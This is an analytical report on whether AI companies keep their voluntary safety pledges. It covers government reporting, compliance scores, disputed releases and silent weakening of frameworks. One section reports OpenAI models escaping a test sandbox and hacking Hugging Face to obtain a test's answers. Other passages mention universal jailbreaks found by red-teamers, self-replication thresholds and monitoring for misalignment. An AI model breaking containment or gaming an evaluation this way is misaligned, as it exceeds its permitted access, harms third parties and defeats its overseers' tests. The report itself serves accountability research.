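Anthropic must get an outside review of a "significantly redacted" report, but only when the report covers a model that the company thinks has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each make that finding. For models below the automated research threshold, Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a report that nobody outside can evaluate, unless the Trust asks for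 a review.

### What governments receive

A pledge to a government at least has a recipient, but the government might not receive a report or have an official whose job is to read it.

| Pledge | Who receives the reports | Who may question the company | What follows a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The public | Nobody in particular | A reminder from the administration |
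| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | The OECD, which publishes them | Nobody in particular | Nothing specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The public, with more detail for the home government and other trusted actors | Nobody in particular | Nothing specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An independent committee of the company's own board | The committee and, informally, a federal task force | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
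| Paris Call, November 2026 | No named recipient | National authorities, where they have set or recognised standards | Whatever national law provides |

#### The 2023 White House commitments

The companies promised public reports on their significant new models, including the results of adversarial testing, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But the commitments did not assign any office to collect the reports or check them against the promises. In its fact sheet, available as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House said only that the administration would keep reminding the companies of their obligations to the public and act firmly to protect Americans.

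Even a diligent official would have struggled to decide which models the promises covered. The full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, applies some of them only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promises would cover practically every leading model since, or it could mean the date of each release, in which case a company whose new model only matched its rivals' would owe no report. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, welcomed the pledges as significant but thought they raised a number of questions.

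The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments were still in place when the administration that had offered to remind the companies of them left office in January 2025, and no one else had undertaken to ask about them.

The Trump administration later tried a different approach by letting officials see models for themselves. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an order under which companies can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable in cybersecurity. An agency that has used a model can much better question a company's report about it. But companies can decline to take part, and the agencies cannot approve or block a release.

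#### The G7 code and the OECD

The G7 code has the most organised reporting of any of these pledges. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a common questionnaire for companies that follow the code. The questionnaire's seven sections cover topics such as how a company identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not take part. The OECD published the participants' answers in April 2025.

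Because participating companies all answer the same OECD questionnaire, a reader can quickly see when one describes a procedure and another only an aspiration. However, the companies write their own answers, and the OECD does not audit them. It also cannot penalize a company for answering vaguely or not taking part. In Bovens's scheme, the questionnaire provides information but does not provide for discussion of it.

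#### Seoul, and a private attempt to grade the results

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks but did not arrange for anyone to assess them. Researchers did so unasked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The researchers adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers applied them to twelve companies, making 780 judgements in total. For each judgement, they published a score, the passages of the framework that supported it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company could see where it had lost points.

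The overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion.

Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the peer ceiling (75%). The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic got 75%. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, meaning staff who independently check whether their colleagues follow the rules.

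These gaps are harder to excuse than the ones in risk analysis. Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But banks and airlines have long had risk officers and auditors, and an AI company could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough.

Stelling and colleagues found that no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their reports without interference. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this. Its July 2026 policy lets reviewers of its risk reports publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. Stelling and colleagues also objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in passages about major decisions like pausing development. If a company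 has promised only to consider a pause, an outsider can't easily show that it broke its word.

The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. A firm would get no credit for excellent auditors that its framework doesn't mention, and it would lose no points for ignoring its own framework. Some of the frameworks have also changed since they were scored. The researchers concluded more broadly that the frameworks work more naturally as tools for a company's own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account, and this conclusion holds up better than any particular percentage.

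#### The White House accord and its deadlines

The pledge that six companies made to President Trump on 29 September 2026 has two names. Mascellino and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same pact, since Duball describes the same six signatories, the same White House meeting and the same four layers of control.

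The accord creates more reporting than the earlier American pledge, but the reports, including the external auditor's, go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories did not promise to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. An auditor who finds a serious fault may therefore have to rely on the directors to act on it.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

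- By **31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By **31 January 2027**, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The list of companies names SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI. The dates are an improvement, because anyone can notice on 1 January if a company has not hired an auditor. They are less helpful for judging quality, because the signatories agreed to have minimum standards in place but each will write its own. As Stan points out, no date applies to the auditor's work, so a board committee that meets in January may have only the company's own account. The meeting is also the least firm commitment. According to *Trump's AI task force sets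 deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the White House used the word "aim" for the meeting but not for the audit or the standards.

The task force comes closest to being a forum outside the companies. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

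After a test model of Anthropic's submitted visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear how the leaders would respond to such failures. The White House has plenty of informal influence over companies that want its goodwill, but a company cannot know what consequences a late report would bring, and they might depend on its relationship with the president.

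According to Duball, Trump also told reporters after the accord was signed that models were complex and that it was very hard for anybody to come in and examine them. That difficulty is a reason to give auditors more time and better access, which the accord does not guarantee.

#### The Paris Call

Developers that joined the Paris Call did not say who would receive the disclosures they promised, or by when. Any of the governments that signed could reasonably ask a company about its progress, and a refusal would look bad, but the company has not promised to reply. National authorities have a stronger claim to an answer where they have set or recognised safety standards, because the signatories accepted their oversight. But a regulator with legal powers would not need the Paris Call to ask its questions.

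### How reporting does on the three-part test

The companies have answered in part. They publish a lot, and Anthropic's risk reports in particular explain decisions as well as listing test results. But most readers have no right to a reply. Employees and directors are best placed to ask follow-up questions, and OpenAI's executives seem to have disregarded employees who raised the right problem in time.

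There is little evidence that reporting has changed the companies' conduct. The best example is Anthropic's decision to track gaps in its testing, which followed an internal review and concerned a fault the company considered minor. Reporting may do more good than this suggests, because engineers might test more carefully if they know a result will appear in a system card, but there would be little public evidence of this.

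None of these reporting arrangements has clearly had negative consequences for a company. The pledges to governments specify no penalty for a false, late or missing report. The directors who receive reports under the White House accord could dismiss an executive over a bad audit, but the companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire the auditors.

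## Have the companies kept their promises?

No official body checks the older promises, so academics, campaigners and journalists have tried to do it themselves. Their results vary widely, partly because they measured different things.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept the pledge they made to the Biden administration in 2023. It splits the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. For example, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three questions about whether the company describes how it secures the weights, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

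The researchers applied the indicators to all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, making 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each one separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and newspaper investigations did not affect the scores.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%.

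| Commitment | What it asks for, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Marking AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publishing models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Safety research, privacy, protecting children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Telling governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
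| Red-teaming | Having staff and outsiders attack a model to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Supporting work on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewarding outsiders who find flaws in AI systems | 34% |
| Model weight security | Protecting unreleased weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir zero for weight security in the text but full marks in the results table. That discrepancy accounts for the whole gap between 17% and 23%. At least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

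A zero means the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might also guard its weights well but not describe its defences, because a description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without much danger.

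Some of the high scores are generous. Companies that make no image or audio models got the watermarking points automatically, though the eight that make them still averaged 84%. All sixteen earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

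A zero for public reporting is closer to evidence of a breach, because the companies did promise to publish this information. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Some of the other eleven may not have been obliged to publish any, because the July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and the September version covered only those more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without establishing that either text covered it.

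The 53% is therefore best read as the share of the pledge that companies were visibly fulfilling at the end of 2024. It does not show that they broke the other 47%, or how much of the pledge they are fulfilling in 2026.

### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is much easier to check. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, set up a Seoul Commitment Tracker to do so. According to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the promise.

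That strict standard puts very different companies in the same group. Meta had published a framework a week before the summit, xAI had published a draft, and Mistral does not appear on METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories are on that list. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. All six agreed to write a framework when they signed, though some might reply that they do not build frontier models and so have nothing to write one for.

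Lateness was also a problem. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's February draft was mostly placeholders. The company did not publish a fuller version until August 2025.

### Grading the companies on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators within each area as they saw fit. The institute then averaged their grades.

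Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades cover safety in general, and promises are a small part of them. One indicator concerns the Seoul commitments. Others cover scores on public safety benchmarks, military uses of AI, and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though no pledge required it to. Companies also get credit for completing the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did. A company could therefore keep every promise and still get a poor grade, or break an ambitious promise and still outscore a rival that had promised nothing.

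Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection is partly fair, since one indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once the weights are released. But Mistral could publish a safety framework even if it releases its weights, and it promised to do so in Seoul.

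Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its framework. This doesn't make the grades wrong, and the institute published the evidence it gave the reviewers. But it kept each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one harsh or lenient reviewer changed a company's result.

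The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Having a framework, having a good one and following it

Trackers and indexes tend to combine three separate questions:

- **Has the company published a framework?** Anyone can check this, and for the original Seoul signatories the answer is yes for ten out of sixteen.
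- **Is the framework any good?** Experts can judge this from the text. Stelling and colleagues did so when they gave twelve frameworks between 8% and 34%, and one of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's index covers the same ground.
- **Does the company follow it?** Answering this takes knowledge of what happened inside the company, as well as a rule clear enough to break.

The Midas Project's Seoul tracker used a single grade to cover both the policies as written and, where there was evidence, their implementation, so a low grade could mean either that a company wrote a weak rule or that it ignored a strong one. The index's reviewers also criticised four companies for weakening their pause commitments, which is changing a promise rather than breaking it.

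The question of whether companies follow their frameworks gets the least attention. When the companies made the Seoul pledge, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people talked about which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether anyone was following them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found, in Gallagher's summary, that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. It also found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain, even though twelve companies had published or updated one in 2025.

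### Three disputed releases

The limited evidence about compliance comes mainly from individual cases. The Midas Project collects these on its Watchtower site, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations. Gallagher, writing on the group's behalf, describes three cases. The Midas Project is the accuser in all three, so the companies' replies deserve particular attention.

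#### xAI and the honesty threshold

xAI's framework of August 2025 already ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the honesty test.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that honesty matters more in a coding model, if anything, because such models often act on a computer with little supervision.

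xAI's reply disputes the scope of the rule and leaves the score alone. The remaining question is whether the framework exempted coding models, and the rule as Gallagher gives it has no such exception. An exemption might be reasonable, since MASK tests what a model tells people, but a company that wants one should write it down before it releases the model. Of the three cases, this looks most like a broken promise. The evidence is still second-hand, and a fuller version of xAI's reasoning could change the picture.

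xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That might mean the company had begun to take the threshold seriously, or that the model happened to fall on the right side of it.

#### OpenAI and safeguards against its own model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The dispute is about which safeguards this label required.

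The rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risks of each capability level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. When OpenAI uses a model that is High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale, the safeguards include, without further condition, protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developers' intentions. According to the risks column, however, a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could become a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

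In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact. It said this did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards. It added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

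The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore breaking a new California law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the company, the model in question had gone through its full testing and governance process. OpenAI said that indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, answered that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous.

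OpenAI's interpretation has some basis. Elsewhere in the framework, a table of capabilities the company is still researching links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards. An outside reader was also unsure about the rule before this dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

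Still, the critics have the better reading. OpenAI's reading requires adding a condition from the description of the risk to the list of requirements. OpenAI also announced this reading in the document that introduced the model, when it could have clarified the framework first.

Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, the model may have had long-range autonomy. The company conceded that it had no robust way to measure this. Its system card describes signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and reports that American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. That may fall short of the framework's definition, which requires enough autonomy to carry out something like a serious cyberattack, but nobody outside the company has settled whether it does. California's attorney general would not say whether there was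 an investigation.

#### Google and the updated Deep Think

Google's framework promises new safety evaluations when an updated model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

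The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had therefore been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

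The timing suggests which model was running but does not prove it. This may not matter much, because a score that more than doubles is hard to call anything but a material increase in performance. The promise therefore seems to have applied whether Google had changed the underlying model or only how it was used.

It is still unknown whether the additional evaluations were the ones the framework called for. If Google ran the required evaluations before the launch but did not publish them, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but no one outside the company could tell. The accusation against Google is therefore weaker than the one against xAI, where the number and the limit are both public.

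### Did the Hugging Face hack cross a red line?

A more serious dispute followed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

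Several safety experts thought the models had done enough to qualify (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed based on a plain reading of the text but conceded that its vagueness left room for argument. For instance, the models may not have used the most severe kind of flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

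OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not explain why the attack didn't count, and it did not name the unreleased model.

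The hack also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards would seem to apply even on OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all of its training runs and other uses of models with tools. The framework requires those safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could perhaps argue that a test doesn't count. If that is right, the rule did not cover one of the situations in which a model could do the most damage.

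### Promises that companies did keep

Companies have also kept their promises in some cases, including at the launch that caused the dispute over misalignment. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards against misuse by customers.

OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. The company trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, set up a two-stage system to monitor conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier features to verify their identity. Users could notice some of the effects. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains to customers that the monitors redirect high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

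It is debatable whether OpenAI's safeguards were strong enough. Its framework asks for safeguards that are robust and "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on many different harmful requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because it could also detect and ban people who used such tricks. It published these results, so outsiders can at least disagree with its judgement.

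On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to research.

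This is probably the best public example of a company slowing down after a warning from its own framework. But OpenAI may not have done everything the framework required. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, yet some Astra training continued under the new controls. That would be consistent with the rule if those controls met the Critical standard, or if the duty to halt began only once OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. In August, it said only that it could not rule this out. But with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had acted as though being unable to rule out a threshold was enough.

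All of these details come from OpenAI. An outsider can see that the company announced a pause, but not how much work stopped.

### Can anyone calculate a compliance rate?

Neither available figure is an overall rate of kept promises. The 53% from Wang and colleagues measures public evidence of compliance, which can differ from compliance itself. The ten out of sixteen for the Seoul frameworks is a compliance rate, but only for the promise to publish.

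Nobody can calculate how often companies keep the promises in their frameworks, because nobody has a usable list of every occasion on which a rule required a company to do something. A researcher would also need evidence of what the company did each time. Watchtower collects suspicious cases, which helps to find violations but doesn't show how many rules companies followed. The rate would also depend heavily on the unit being counted, since the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex alone could count as one breach, one promise kept, or both.

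The known cases could also understate the problem. All three disputed releases were discovered because a company published a score, a system card or a new model that an outsider could compare with the rule. If a company skipped a test on a model it used only internally, outsiders would have no such evidence. Companies that publish more therefore give critics more to check, and OpenAI may appear so often in this record partly because it discloses a lot.

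Vague rules also distort any count of broken promises, because critics can catch a company breaking its framework far more easily if the framework contains a number, as xAI's did, than if it promises only to keep risks acceptable.

A company can also follow its rules by deciding that they don't apply yet. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative could be a ruinous delay. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if such pressure did sway a company's judgement, the company would still appear to have followed its rules.

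### What would the companies have done anyway?

Even a reliable compliance rate would not show that the promises made a difference, because a company may promise what it already does. No study has established what these companies would have done without their commitments. The scores from Wang and colleagues give some reason to suspect that, for at least some of the commitments, the companies would have acted much the same.

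The seven companies that signed the White House pledge in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed that September scored 45%. The researchers doubted that the extra time explained the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended. They thought it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Similarly, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

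A convincing study would score each company before and after it signed, then compare the changes with those at similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once. Earlier scores would be hard to reconstruct because companies often remove old documents from their websites. A comparison group would be even harder to find because most of the leading American developers signed. Apple, which signed only five months before evidence collection ended, scored 13%, which is weak evidence of what a company looks like soon after signing. But Apple was not a typical AI developer, so its low score is little evidence of how OpenAI or Google would have behaved.

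The Astra pause has the same problem. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the warning under its framework and the attack on Hugging Face. A company with no framework might well have stopped training for two weeks after its models hacked another business.

The misuse safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex are slightly better evidence that a promise changed what a company did. There had been no comparable disaster, OpenAI was unsure that the model had reached the threshold, and the safeguards inconvenienced some paying customers. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to act before anything went wrong. But California had begun requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks just over a month earlier, so the promise was no longer purely voluntary.

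## What happens when a company rewrites its promise?

A company that writes its own standard can comply with it by loosening it. Suppose Larkfield promises not to release any model that gives useful help in more than two of 100 attempts to plan a biological attack, and its new model helps in five. If Larkfield raises the limit to six before the release, it breaks no rule, and anyone who reads only the current framework will conclude that the company complied.

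Never changing a framework would also cause problems, because companies had to guess about future models when they wrote the first ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep itself running. A year later, Anthropic concluded that abilities at that level did not need such safeguards, and decided that reaching the threshold would lead to further testing instead.

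The Seoul signatories allowed for changes to their promises, as long as they announced the changes and explained why. How much can a reader learn from those announcements?

### Measuring silent revision

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven companies had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments through them, in four steps:

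1. **Find the commitments.** These are statements in which the company binds itself to a practice, however firmly, from "must" down to "may".
2. **Trace each one into the next version.** The company may have kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. It may also have added new ones. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.
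3. **Decide whether the change is material.** A material change alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how firm it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Mere rewording does not count.
4. **Compare the change with the company's own account.** A change is announced if a reader of the account alone would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent.

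Zhu then calculated two silent revision rates:

> Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
>
> Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Imagine that Larkfield's second framework makes ten material changes.

| Change | Direction | What Larkfield announces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yearly outside audit | Added | "We have added an audit." | Announced |
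| Test results within 30 days of a release, down from 60 | Strengthened | "We will publish results sooner." | Announced |
| Tests every twelve months, up from six | Weakened | "We will test less often." | Announced |
| No more tests for help with cyberattacks | Removed | "We have dropped our cyberattack tests." | Announced |
| Background checks only for staff who handle model weights | Weakened | "We have updated our staff security rules." | Partially announced |
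| One manager approves access to weights, instead of two | Weakened | The same sentence | Partially announced |
| Security training twice a year, instead of once | Strengthened | The same sentence | Partially announced |
| The board "may" review each release, instead of "will" | Weakened | Nothing | Silent |
| No early access for government testers | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| A hotline for worried staff | Added | Nothing | Silent |

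Larkfield's strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%, and its lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Excluding the two new commitments, Larkfield weakened or removed six of eight (75%). It failed to fully announce four of those six changes (67%) and one of the two commitments it strengthened (50%).

### What Zhu found

The real figures are similar. Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The two measures differ on about a third of the changes, where the company pointed to a group of commitments and left readers to find the change themselves.

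Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed. They also added 173 commitments, and including these lowers the share to just under half of all material changes. The new commitments might make up for the lost ones, but that depends on what they contain, which these counts don't measure.

Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. This means companies were about as likely to mention the general subject of a weakening as of a strengthening, but they explained the change more clearly when it made the rule stricter. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write the announcements may just be keen on the new measures.

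Longer accounts did little to reduce silence. Accounts with more separate items did somewhat better, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Microsoft listed six items to cover 21 material changes, and its strict rate was the highest, at 86%. The most reliable format is a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions. Zhu checked one of them in full and found that it marked all five material changes in that revision, while the written summaries alongside it left two of those changes unclear.

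The 64% excludes xAI because the company published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 with an edited one under the same label. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, and the replacement dropped those that would only match them.

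### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that Zhu, who had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis, was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. The later reliability checks also used Claude models, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study.

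The models agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment. They had more trouble distinguishing announced changes from partially announced ones. Two models that coded a sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes for how well the company had announced a change, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

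The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

The difference between 70% and 52% is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treats each change as independent, although dozens may come from one revision with one announcement. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which is reassuring, but the gap in one of those seven was only two percentage points. Nobody has calculated comparable rates for other industries' standards, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

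### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known pause commitment of any AI company. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures for them.

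Version 2.0, in October 2024, softened this. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance but were quicker or simpler to introduce. Zhu classed this as a silent weakening. In its list of changes, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

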